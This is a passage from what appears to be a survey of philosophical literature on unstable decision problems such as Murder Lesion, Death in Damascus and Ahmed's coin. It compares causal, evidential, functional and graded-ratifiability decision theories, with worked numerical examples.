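| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2 | shoot | keep deliberating |
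| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 | either act | either act |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | −6.8 | refrain | keep deliberating |

Armendt calls Full Information an "adornment" to causal decision theory. He allows that it may be excellent advice but sees it as a separate rule about gathering evidence. He says the same of Frank Arntzenius's stricter requirement, proposed in 2008, that a rational person always be at a resting point. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, groups all three as champions of one "dynamic deliberation approach". The practical differences between their views are small for an agent with unlimited time.

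### An agent with no time to deliberate

Suppose that Alfred is about to step out of range and Mary has time for only one calculation. On Armendt's account, she should shoot. Joyce's principle doesn't forbid this, because it covers only information she can get without losing anything, and further thought would lose her the opportunity. Armendt reports that Joyce would agree that an agent can rationally stop deliberating early when continuing would do her harm. In this case, causal decision theory does recommend the act that Egan called irrational.

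Armendt accepts this result and denies that it is counterintuitive, given what Mary believes when she acts. His denial is more plausible if she has no time to register her decision. If she notices herself taking aim and still has a moment to stop, she has new evidence about the lesion, and U may already rank lowering the gun above firing.

The blackjack comparison is also less exact than Joyce needs. The player doesn't know what her card will be, and she expects to do better if she looks at it. Mary knows the rates and payoffs, so she can foresee where her deliberation will lead. By her starting beliefs, shooting now is worth 2. If she deliberates, she will end up indifferent and shoot with a probability of about 9/28. By the same starting beliefs, that is worth only 9/28 × 2, or about 0.64, if her final choice is independent of whether she has the lesion, and less if people with the lesion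 are more likely to end up shooting. So her starting beliefs give her a reason not to deliberate, even if deliberating takes no time or effort.

This is awkward for Armendt, who suggests that an agent should seek more information only when she expects to do at least as well by seeking it as by acting now. If Mary foresaw the outcome and followed that advice, she would shoot at once. Joyce can answer that Mary's starting beliefs are defective and should not be used to assess anything, because a perfectly rational agent who saw herself as free would never have held them. As Plommer says, Joyce's grounds for deliberating are then epistemic. Mary should revise her beliefs because they are inconsistent with each other, whether or not she expects to gain by it.

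In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz uses the same point against Egan's cases in general. If shooting were the rational choice and Mary knew that she was rational, she would know that she was going to shoot, so she could not remain confident that she lacked the lesion. The beliefs Egan initially gives Mary therefore suit only someone who doubts her own rationality. Schwarz thinks it unclear whether the norms for ideal agents apply to such a person. He compares her to someone who never makes mistakes when factorising numbers but falsely believes that she often does, and asks how confident that person should be in her latest answer.

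### An agent who does not expect to do what looks best

The remaining case is one where Mary has good reason to doubt that she will do what she judges best. Suppose she has found that her judgments about such things have no effect on what she does, because whether she acts depends on whether she has the nerve at the time. Learning that U(shoot) is 2 then does not change her 24% probability of shooting or her 20% probability of having the lesion. She has used all her free information at the outset, and according to the theory, she should shoot. If she does, the probability that she will miss is still 2/3.

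Joyce's chance-device argument doesn't apply here. It showed that shooting is a good bet if Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot while P(lesion) stays at 0.2, because shooting is then no longer evidence of the lesion. In this case Mary does not become more confident, so shooting and the lesion remain correlated.

Joyce's wording of the story suggests this reading. The lesion strengthens people's nerve, and most people without it cannot bring themselves to shoot. This explains the correlation by differences in what people can make themselves do, rather than in what they think best. Anyone given the same information would calculate a U of 2, with or without the lesion, so it is not obvious why that result should be evidence about the lesion.

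Joyce considered several ways the lesion might be related to the choice, including working only through the agent's beliefs and desires or causing the act directly. He thought that an agent who believes the lesion causes the act directly cannot fully regard herself as free. His argument uses the version in which missing is worth 1 and shooting dominates. If the lesion fixes the rates of shooting at 80% and 10%, Mary's probability of shooting can never exceed 0.8. She would be certain that shooting was best and still think there was at least a 20% chance that she would not shoot. Joyce suggested that such a person needs a prediction of her behaviour more than a reason to act.

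This limits the reply more than Joyce admits. People often decide what to do while doubting that they will do it. A smoker who has failed to quit four times can still ask whether quitting is best. If causal decision theory applies to such people, it implies that this version of Mary should shoot, and Egan's objection stands. If it applies only to agents who are sure they will act on their judgment, Joyce has answered Egan for those agents. Lewis's remark about metatickles, that a decision theory should also guide partly rational people, applies here too.

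A causal decision theorist could also defend the advice to shoot. Mary is 80% confident that she lacks the lesion, and nothing she does now can give it to her. Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, but people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also mostly do badly, and causal decision theorists do not count that against the choice. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, similarly concludes that Egan's cases refute causal decision theory only if Newcomb cases already do. But the cases differ in that a two-boxer still thinks, after choosing, that taking both boxes was better, whereas Mary, once she has decided to shoot, thinks she should have refrained.

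### Near-perfect correlations

Joyce also considered a version in which, at the resting point, 99.9% of people in Mary's position shoot if they have the lesion and 0.1% shoot if they do not. P(lesion) is still 0.25, and both acts are still worth 0. If Mary then decides to shoot, she will be 99.7% confident that she has the lesion and will miss, though Joyce gave the figure as more than 99.9%. He held that shooting remains permissible however strong the correlation is, because people who refrain almost always pass up a shot that would have hit.

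In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) criticise this kind of verdict and defend a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. In their version of the Damascus case, Death is never wrong, life is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. The resting probability of travelling is 0.4995, so the man may pay a dollar to go to Aleppo, knowing that he will die wherever he goes. They ask why he should pay when he does not have to.

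The causal answer is that the journey seems to him worth the dollar because, before he sets out, he thinks it 50.05% likely that Death is in Damascus. Soares and Levinstein find little comfort in that, since he also knows that he will not survive. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theory is harder to defend here because travelling is not the dominant option.

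Egan's paper includes a case in which attempting a plan is perfectly correlated with its failure. A time traveller wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria and can either smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. The traveller is well equipped and would expect to prevent the fire if it were not known to have happened. Egan thought it irrational to attempt a plan that one knows will fail. Suppose preventing the fire is worth 10, smuggling out the document is worth a certain 6, and a failed attempt to prevent the fire is worth 0. If x is the probability of making the attempt, and the traveller is sure that it would have succeeded if and only if it is never made, its value is 10(1 − x). The two plans tie at x = 0.4, and by Joyce's reasoning the traveller may then choose to try to prevent the fire, even though the attempt is known to fail.

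Plommer raises a difficulty about carrying out such a choice. As Mary's finger moves towards the trigger, she will presumably become more confident that she is going to shoot, and any increase above the resting value makes refraining better. In the near-perfect case, a rise in P(shoot) from 0.25 to 0.30 lowers U(shoot) from 0 to about −2. Joyce answers that if Mary can still change her mind, she has not finished deciding, and the same reasoning will bring her back to the resting value. If she cannot, the new evidence has come too late for her to use.

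### A second button

Egan had a second case, which he thought more people would find convincing. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, and he very much wants to live. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz values pressing at −90 if Paul is a psychopath and at 10 if he is not, and doing nothing at 0. If all psychopaths press the button and nobody else does, the resting point is where Paul gives pressing a probability of 10%, which makes both options worth 0.

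In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed argued that causal decision theorists cannot be satisfied with this tie. As Schwarz reports it, the argument adds a second button that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing this button costs a small fee but is not evidence that the agent is a psychopath.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press the first button | −90 | 10 |
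| Press the second button | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Paul could only press the second button or do nothing, he should press it, since he is confident that he is not a psychopath and pressing would not change that. If he had to press one button or the other, he should press the first, because it is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath. So the first button is better than the second, and the second is better than doing nothing. Ahmed inferred that the first must be better than doing nothing, the verdict Joyce and others had tried to avoid.

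Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the first button depends on what else Paul can do. When he must press one of the two buttons, he can work out that he will press the first, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and expects pressing it to be worth −90. When he must choose between the first button and doing nothing, he ends up 90% confident that he is not a psychopath, and pressing the button is worth 0. With all three options available, he should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press the first button.

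This answer is consistent, but it lets Paul's preference between two acts depend on which other acts are available. Evidential decision theory avoids such shifts as long as the probabilities of the states given each act stay the same. A causal decision theorist who follows Joyce has to accept these shifts, because Paul's options affect what he expects to do, and his expectations are evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

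### The intuition against shooting

Many people still think that Mary should simply refrain. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, calls Egan's counterexamples "compelling" and proposes a new theory of rational decision to accommodate them. Egan noted that some people lack the intuition about Murder Lesion, but he found that nearly everyone shares it about Paul's button.

Joyce gave reasons to distrust the intuition. Psychologists have found many stable and widely shared errors in how people evaluate acts, including paying too much attention to gains and losses relative to the status quo. Here, refraining looks like the status quo and shooting looks like a gamble. Joyce redescribed the case so that life in the country is good, but Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, which would lower the value of life there to −10. Killing him keeps it at 0, and missing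 lowers it to −40. Every outcome is 10 lower than before, so the differences between outcomes are unchanged, but Joyce expected at least some people to feel less comfortable about refraining. He cited no experiment on this pair of cases, so this is a conjecture.

He also suspected that people do not really believe the 20% figure. They may confuse Mary's chance of having the lesion with her chance of having it given that she shoots, or they may find the question so hard that they choose the safest option.

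But risk aversion might be reasonable. Solomon considers combining the deliberative approach with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. A simple version of Buchak's formula squares the probability of the better outcome. With that formula, shooting is initially worth −30 + 0.8² × 40 = −4.4, so Mary should refrain. But as she becomes more confident that she will refrain, she also becomes more confident that she would hit if she shot. The options tie when P(lesion) and P(shoot) are both about 0.13. So this much risk aversion makes her less likely to shoot, but deliberation still ends in a tie.

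Armendt explains the intuition differently. People who consider the case imagine Mary deciding to shoot, see that she would then probably have the lesion, and conclude that she should refrain. They don't go on to consider that if she is going to refrain, she probably lacks the lesion and would do better to shoot. Armendt sees no good reason to stop before this second step.

Soares and Levinstein think Joyce's account comes "close to right" on Paul's button, because Paul ends up confident that he will not press it. But the account still permits him to press, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks that pressing is irrational.

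A better defence of the intuition is that the two possible mistakes differ in size. If Mary decides to shoot, she will think refraining would have been better by 16.7. If she decides to refrain, she will think shooting would have been better by only 7.9. Several later rules of choice give weight to this difference. Joyce replies that U already includes it. At the resting point, the 16.7 has a weight of 9/28 and the 7.9 a weight of 19/28, which gives 5.4 in each case. Favoring refraining because of the difference would therefore count it twice. This reply assumes that Mary should discount the larger mistake because she thinks she is less likely to make it.

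## Choosing when the options are tied, 2008 to 2025

Suppose the man in Damascus has taken into account everything he can learn by deliberating. He is 50% confident that he will go to Aleppo, thinks Death's book is equally likely to list either city, and values each option at 0.5. Further calculation will not break the tie, but he must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Causal decision theorists who agree up to this point disagree about what he may do next and whether their theory applies to that choice.

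### Arntzenius on foreseeable regret

In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person should never know in advance that they will regret their choice, a maxim he took from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien".

His example is Johnny, who faces Egan's button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth −100 to Johnny if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance if he presses and no chance if he doesn't. U(press) is 8.9 at the start. Once he is sure he will press, it drops to −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), and he would rather leave the button alone. If he becomes sure he will leave it alone, pressing is worth 10, so he will regret either decision as soon as he has made it.

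As a remedy, Arntzenius required that a rational person's act probabilities be in equilibrium when deliberation ends. An ideally rational person would be in equilibrium all along, so the step-by-step revisions serve only to show that an equilibrium exists. Johnny is in equilibrium when his probability of pressing is 10/99, or about 10%, which makes his probability of being a psychopath 1/11. Arntzenius gives 10/110 and 9/110 for these probabilities, but at those values pressing would still be worth 1.

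Arntzenius called this state a mixed decision. It consists only of the agent's degrees of belief about what it will do, whereas Harper's mixed acts involve a chance device. Arntzenius pointed out that people rarely have such a device in their heads, and that having one would change the problem by giving them infinitely many new options. On his view, decision theory evaluates beliefs about acts rather than the acts themselves, which he admitted was "odd, to say the least". Soares and Levinstein therefore read him as silent about which acts are rational, while Armendt takes him to recommend performing the mixed act whose probabilities match the agent's degrees of belief.

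Arntzenius added that when a problem has several equilibria, an ideally rational person is always in one with the highest utility. This gives a welcome result in the earlier example, where A and B were worth 10 to those who chose them and C was worth 1, because an even division between A and B is worth 10.5. But when an equilibrium puts all the probability on one act, its utility is the V of that act, so the addition ranks such equilibria as evidential decision theory ranks acts. Few causal decision theorists would accept the result in Sobel's popcorn case, where being certain of going to the lobby is worth 9 and being certain of staying is worth −0.02. The addition implies that the man should be confident that he will go, and hence that there is popcorn, although he has learned nothing about the vendor and was 97% sure there was none.

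### Two principles about regret

Arntzenius defended the maxim with a principle he called Weak Desire Reflection, under which an act's present value should equal the average of its possible values after the agent gets new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. If a friend who shared your beliefs and values learned something more and could only advise you, you should surely follow the advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as that friend.

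Evidential decision theory violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The expected value V is $9 for taking only the opaque box and $2 for taking both. But an agent who is about to see the contents knows that, whatever she sees, taking both will then look better by $1.

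Causal decision theory satisfies the principle here, and even in unstable cases if the new evidence is the agent's own choice. The man values Aleppo at 0.1 if he learns that he is going there and at 0.9 if he learns he is staying. At p = 0.5, the average is 0.5, his current value for it. This is the identity U(A) = Σ P(B) × U(A|B) again. Johnny's initial 8.9 is likewise the average of −89 and 10, with weights of 1/90 and 89/90.

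The objection to causal decision theory therefore needs ratifiability, the stronger principle that nobody should choose an act that will look worse than an alternative once they have chosen it. The story of the friend doesn't support this principle, because a friend who knew only which city the man was going to choose would always recommend the other one, and the man would make the advice out of date by taking it.

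The man still has this kind of regret under Arntzenius's own solution. He has no reason to regret being 50% confident that he will travel, but once he is on the road to Aleppo, he will still prefer Damascus by 0.9 to 0.1.

### Joyce's case for picking

Joyce let an agent at equilibrium pick any of the tied acts despite the foreseeable regret, as he let Mary, or toss a coin of any bias. As in his reply about Mary's two possible mistakes, he thought that a separate requirement of ratifiability would count the same consideration twice. For two options, the identity shows why:

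U(A) − U(B) = P(A) × [U(A|A) − U(B|A)] + P(B) × [U(A|B) − U(B|B)]

The bracket after P(A) compares A with B on the supposition that the agent does A, which is the comparison used to test whether A is ratifiable. In the Damascus case, with A as Aleppo, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0. The −0.8 is the regret the man would have in Aleppo, and the 0.8 is the regret he would have if he stayed. Someone who rejects Aleppo because of the −0.8 counts that regret twice and ignores the 0.8.

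This is a good answer to anyone who accepts U as the right comparison and wants to subtract something for regret, but it is less effective against Harper. When an agent commits to A, P(A) rises to 1, the second term vanishes, and the bracket after P(A) is the whole comparison. Harper can therefore say that he counts the bracket once, using the probabilities that come with the choice instead of those that precede it.

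Wedgwood argues for using the later probabilities by analogy with belief. A person's evidence might strongly support the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", yet believing it would be irrational, because it is very improbable given that one believes it. Wedgwood infers that a belief should be guided by the probability of the proposition given that one believes it, and that a choice should likewise be guided by probabilities given that one makes it. A causal decision theorist can reply that the two cases differ because believing the proposition makes its second half false, while going to Aleppo does not cause Death to be there.

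### Whether a pick undermines itself

Both cities are permissible at p = 0.5, but if the man picks Aleppo and notices that he has, the two are no longer tied. Schwarz goes further with the psychopath button and concludes that an agent who keeps track of her own deliberation can neither decide to press it nor decide to leave it alone, because once she had decided, the other option would have the higher U.

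Joyce defended Mary's permission to shoot by distinguishing revocable from irrevocable choices, and the same distinction applies here. While the man can still turn his camel round, he has not finished deciding, and once he can't, the evidence comes too late to change his choice. So the theory never both permits and forbids the same act given the same beliefs.

Oddly, however, the distinction implies that the man should give up utility to commit himself even when commitment doesn't improve his odds. Suppose he can change direction all night, and the book is 90% accurate about where he ends up, whether he commits himself now or keeps his options open. If he leaves the choice open, he should expect a 10% chance of survival, because he is predicting a later decision that the book probably predicts correctly. If he locks himself into a carriage bound for Aleppo, the U of that act on his present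 beliefs is 0.5. He should therefore give up nearly 0.4 units of utility for the lock, although nine in ten of the people who do so will also die. The two values differ because he predicts his later choice but treats his present one as under his control.

Soares and Levinstein raise a problem about how the agent breaks the tie. If he is often in such situations and is 50% confident of each act at equilibrium, he should end up doing each about half the time. If he doesn't, he has neglected evidence about himself. They conclude that he should use something like a mental coin whose bias matches his beliefs. Joyce's view does not require this in a single case, but his principle of Full Information does rule out a known habit of picking Aleppo. An agent with that habit could predict that he would go there, and the cities would not be tied, so whatever breaks the tie must be something he cannot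 foresee.

Armendt thinks the remaining differences between these views matter little in practice. The exact equilibrium of a lopsided problem is hard to find, so a requirement to find it would be hard to follow. An agent who recognises the kind of problem it is in can skip the calculation and "just pick", which he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could also accept. With more than two options, the agent also needs a way to rule out those that would not survive deliberation.

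### Critics who want a definite answer

Some critics think that deliberation ought to settle on one option. Wedgwood holds that Johnny's predicament is not a paradox and that it is plainly rational not to press. He was attacking the requirement of ratifiability, which neither option meets, but his complaint applies equally to a theory that leaves the two tied. Ahmed, using an example with a second, slightly more expensive button, also argued that a causal decision theorist could not stop at a tie, but he concluded that the theory must favor pressing. The two conclusions are compatible because Ahmed's is about what causal decision theory implies and Wedgwood's is about what is rational. Together they would refute the theory if Schwarz's reply to Ahmed's argument fails.

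There is much less reason to demand a definite answer in the symmetric Damascus case, because nothing in the man's beliefs or values distinguishes the cities and a rule that chose Aleppo would be arbitrary. Wedgwood himself allows that this case may be truly paradoxical, with no rational choice possible. Ahmed's next example avoids the difficulty by adding a third option that seems clearly better than both cities.

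### A coin for sale

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed imagined a merchant who offers the man a fair coin for a small fee. If the man buys it, the toss decides where he goes. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land.

Suppose survival is worth 1, the fee is 0.01, and the book is right 90% of the time about anyone who chooses a city directly. If the man buys the coin, the book is right half the time.

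| | Chance of survival, given the act | U at equilibrium | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Buy the coin | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At equilibrium, the man thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city. The coin also gives him an even chance but costs 0.01, so under causal decision theory he should not buy it. Yet people who buy the coin survive five times as often as people who do not.

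This verdict does not depend on where deliberation stops. Let y be the man's probability that the book lists Aleppo. Then U(Aleppo) is 1 − y, U(Damascus) is y, and U(coin) is 0.49. The values of the two cities add up to 1, so one of them is always worth at least 0.5, which is more than the coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's version of the proof, in which life is worth 10 and the fee is any small amount. If the coin is better than staying in Damascus, then going to Aleppo is better than the coin. Because no beliefs about the book make the coin the best option, neither Armendt's view that an agent may act before reaching equilibrium nor Joyce's requirement to keep thinking justifies choosing it.

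The fee also makes buying the coin unratifiable, just as any cost of randomising made Harper's remedy unratifiable. In Soares and Levinstein's version, life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so buying it is worth $499, while going to one of the cities is worth at least $500. They doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse to buy the coin.

### Causalist replies

Joyce returned to these problems in a 2018 chapter, *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*. Armendt cites it for the point that when there are many options, an agent at equilibrium may find some inferior while others tie for best. The agent then picks among those that tie. In Ahmed's case, the agent picks a city and declines the coin, and Lu confirms that the only equilibrium gives the coin a probability of zero and each city one half. This explains how the theory reaches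 its verdict, but it doesn't give someone who finds the verdict absurd a reason to accept it.

Lu offers several reasons, one of which is that the man could randomise for free. His deliberation might leave him equally likely to choose either city, making him a chance device, as Harper suggested, or he could toss the penny he would have paid the merchant. If Death cannot predict the result, the man is right not to pay, but his chance of survival when he chooses this way is then 0.5, not 0.1. This changes Ahmed's case, in which the man believes that the book will correctly predict his choice nine times in ten unless he buys the coin.

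Lu also doubts that anyone could coherently hold that belief, and asks how Death could have predicted the man's choice if the man himself cannot tell what he will do. Extrapolating from the man's past behaviour is problematic because he has never been in this situation before, and a perfect simulation of his reasoning would only reach the same even odds.

A plausible answer is that the man may be unable to foresee how he will break a tie even though something about him determines it. A predictor who knew that he was restless, or that he liked sleeping in his own bed, might do better than chance. Soares and Levinstein make a related point by calling the man's mental coin pseudo-random, meaning that he can find no pattern in it although Death can. The example also does not require a highly accurate predictor. With a fee of 0.01, buyers do better on average if the book is right more than 51%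 of the time.

Lu's main argument compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches the kicker's muscles and face up to the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. Using it is sensible, since it removes the information the goalkeeper relies on. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is now useless, because the goalkeeper has already decided which way to dive. Ahmed's case resembles the second, and Lu suspects that people who want to buy the coin are imagining the first.

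This may explain some people's reaction, but the second goalkeeper's record is as puzzling as Death's. If he has saved 99% of ordinary shots and only half of those taken with the gadget, an evidential decision theorist will use the gadget and accept the scar. Anyone who finds the gadget obviously useless may not believe the record. The comparison makes the causalist verdict easier to understand, but it would not persuade someone who rejects that verdict in the Damascus case.

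Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly in Ahmed's case if it is a genuine decision problem, but says that rationality requires only making the best of one's situation. Arntzenius gives a reason not to judge theories by how well their followers do. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. V is higher for the Red Sox whichever she hears (2 against 1 if she will win, −1 against −2 if she will lose). So a follower of V always bets on the Red Sox and loses 0.7 per game on average, while a follower of U bets on the Yankees and gains 0.7.

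The baseball case shows that followers of V can also do predictably worse, so poor results alone cannot decide between the two theories. But it does not make the advice about the coin more attractive. In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist can point out that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. In Ahmed's case, neither city is better than the coin in every state. For example, going to Aleppo is worse than buying the coin if the book lists Aleppo and the coin lands tails. The causal decision theorist therefore has to rely on the probabilities, which come from the man's uncertainty about what he will do.

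### The case for functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein use the coin to argue for functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define as the view that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. If Death predicts the man's choice by running a close copy of the man's decision procedure, then when the man imagines a different output, he must also imagine a different entry in the book. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are then each worth 0.1, and buying the coin is worth 0.49. These values do not depend on p, so the man has no instability to resolve. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as an advantage of the theory that it does not need ratification.

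Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of causal decision theory might buy the coin, so they add a mountain to the problem to cover every standard version. The man may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or climb Olympus, and Death is a perfect predictor. Either city is worth 1,000 if Death is elsewhere and 0 if he is there. Climbing is worth 500 if Death is on Olympus, because the man can talk with the gods after he dies, and −1 otherwise. Wherever Death is, each city is at least one point better than the mountain, so a causal decision theorist will choose a city and get 0. An agent who follows functional decision theory climbs and gets 500.

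The recommended act in this example is dominated, which is the feature that divides people over Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance is not a neutral test, because it depends on what one holds fixed when imagining a different act. Causal decision theorists hold the prediction fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the link between the prediction and the decision procedure. A case that presupposes this link is held fixed will not persuade people who take both boxes. Ahmed's coin is the better example for Soares and Levinstein's purpose, because causal decision theorists cannot appeal to dominance there.

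But the coin does not favor functional over evidential decision theory, since V gives the same three values. Soares and Levinstein separate the two theories with a case of blackmail. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Functional decision theory does not, because no output of her decision procedure affects the termites.

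Functional decision theory's verdict therefore depends on why the book is accurate. If Death reasons about the man's decision procedure, the prediction depends on that procedure's output and the man should buy the coin. If Death relies on a trait that merely tends to accompany travelling, as a lesion might accompany smoking, the theory treats the entry as fixed and its verdict can match that of causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper's story does not specify how Death makes the prediction. Soares and Levinstein also acknowledge that they have no full account of when two procedures are similar enough to count, or of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one.

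## Rules that ignore act probabilities, and what they cost, 2016 to 2026

Functional decision theory gives the man in Damascus steady advice, but it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Other philosophers have looked for a theory that gives equally steady advice and recommends taking both boxes.

### Permission that lapses when used

The complaint against causal decision theory is easy to see when a time traveller must choose which of two generals to stop from burning the library of Alexandria. If she expects to stop the general on the right, U favors stopping the one on the left, but once she decides to do that, U favors stopping the one on the right. Gallow argues that she is not genuinely permitted to stop either general, because each permission disappears once she decides to act on it.

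A prohibition can also lapse once the agent violates it. Suppose that only the well-being of actual people matters, and that an agent must choose which of two embryos to fertilise. Either would develop into someone with a life worth living. Whichever she fertilises, she does better than if she had fertilised the other, because the other's interests never count. If she expects to fertilise the embryo on the right, causal decision theory forbids fertilising the one on the left, but if she fertilises that one anyway, it was the correct choice. The case needs no predictor because the instability comes from what she values.

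The library case is self-frustrating, since either choice turns out to be wrong, and the embryo case is self-reinforcing. In 2016, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden used choices of both kinds to argue against causal decision theory. They favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas Gallow favors taking both.

A defender of causal decision theory can answer, as Armendt answered Egan, that the advice should change when the beliefs do. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), replies that the man learns nothing new, because he can work out before choosing Aleppo that choosing it would be evidence that Death is there. A good theory should use that information before it recommends anything. But he cannot simply become more confident that Death is in Aleppo, because choosing Damascus would be evidence that Death is in Damascus. A rule that uses both facts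 has to specify how to combine them.

Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. The ranking must also be complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (if A is at least as rational as B, and B is at least as rational as C, then A is at least as rational as C). Evidential decision theory and Arntzenius's requirement that an agent be in the best equilibrium are both stable. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories are not, because their advice can depend on where deliberation starts.

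### Scoring two options

Ordinary ratifiability is a test that an option passes or fails. Gallow and David James Barnett independently proposed measuring how well or badly each option does on it. Barnett called the idea graded ratifiability in a 2022 paper of that name. With two options, the score of A is

U(A|A) − U(B|A)

and the score of B is U(B|B) − U(A|B). The agent should take the option with the higher score, even if both are negative.

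In Murder Lesion, shooting scores −16.7 and refraining scores −7.9, so under this rule Mary should refrain. Egan wanted this verdict, and Joyce's theory does not give it.

Gallow defends the rule by distinguishing two kinds of evidence an act can provide. The first is about how good the agent's circumstances already are, and the second is about how much the act will improve on them. Evidential decision theory counts both kinds, causal decision theory counts neither, and Gallow counts only the second. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the agent's circumstances are good, but whether we suppose that she takes one box or both, taking one leaves her £1,000 worse off than taking both.

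Two of Gallow's examples use a predictor who is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% about those who go to Aleppo. The predictor is Death in one example and, in the other, a fairy godmother who has left a cake in the city where she expected the agent to go. Survival and cake are each worth 10.

| Problem | Scores | Graded rule | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box −1,000, both boxes 1,000 | both boxes | one box |
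| Murder Lesion | shoot −16.7, refrain −7.9 | refrain | refrain |
| Death, uneven accuracy | Aleppo −2, Damascus −8 | Aleppo | Aleppo |
| Cake, uneven accuracy | Aleppo 2, Damascus 8 | Damascus | Damascus |

Alexander Pruss arrived at the same rule without knowing of Barnett's paper. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, imagines a nearly perfect predictor who put $100 in whichever of two boxes the agent was going to choose. The agent is 75% confident of choosing box A, and box A carries a $10 fee. After the fee, U is about 65 for A and 25 for B, so causal decision theory recommends paying. Pruss thinks this pointless, since the agent will almost certainly find the money whichever box he chooses. The graded rule agrees, with scores of about 90 for A and 110 for B. (Pruss puts the second score at about 100, which leaves out the fee saved.)

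Another of Pruss's cases counts against accepting a tie. Box A holds $60 if the predictor foresaw B and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the predictor foresaw A and nothing otherwise. Without the extra $10 in A, the boxes would be symmetrical and the agent should be indifferent. Pruss infers that the extra $10 should tip the choice to A, which scores −40 to B's −60. In Joyce's theory, the extra $10 only moves the point where deliberation settles. The agent becomes 60% confident of choosing A instead of 50%, each box has an expected value of $30 instead of $25, and either choice is still permissible.

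The two scores combine the agent's conflicting evidence in a simple way. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

[U(A|A) + U(A|B)] − [U(B|A) + U(B|B)]

which is twice the difference between U(A) and U(B) for someone who thinks the two options equally likely. So with two options, the graded rule gives everyone the advice that causal decision theory gives to a person who is evenly undecided. Mary, for example, would value shooting at −4.4 if she were 50% confident that she would shoot. The rule is stable because it replaces her actual act probabilities with one half.

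Joyce could ask why one half is the right figure when Mary's resting point is lower. Gallow can answer that Mary's prediction of her own choice is a poor reason for making that choice. This seems right when the prediction is only a hunch, but less clearly right when she has good evidence about herself, because that is also evidence about whether she has the lesion.

An example of Schwarz's shows what following the rule can be like. A perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box:

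| | Predicted black | Predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the black box, because $2 is more than $1. Schwarz objects that as the agent reaches for the black box, she knows that the white one holds a million dollars and that her choice cannot change this. The graded rule recommends the white box, which scores −999 against −999,998 for the black. But the agent then takes $1 knowing that the black box holds $1,000. Schwarz thinks that this is also irrational and that she ought to remain undecided. The graded rule makes the foreseeable loss much smaller but doesn't remove it, and agents who follow it leave with one dollar less than those who follow evidential decision theory.

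### More than two options

Pruss did not know how to extend the rule to three options. Giving every option an equal probability and maximising U does not work. In the cake case, this recommends Damascus. But if five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and only one to Damascus, an agent who gives each road the same probability is 5/6 confident of going to Aleppo, and U is then higher for Aleppo, although the extra roads don't affect anything she cares about.

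One can instead apply the two-option rule to each pair of options, but the results may form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. In one of Gallow's examples, the predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time.

| | Predicted P | Predicted Q | Predicted R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Take Q | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Take R | $50 | $0 | $0 |

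P outscores Q by 115, Q outscores R by 80, and R outscores P by 15. According to Gallow, Barnett accepts that an agent should then prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Whichever box an agent with those preferences chooses, she prefers another one. Gallow considers such preferences irrational and suspects they are impossible.

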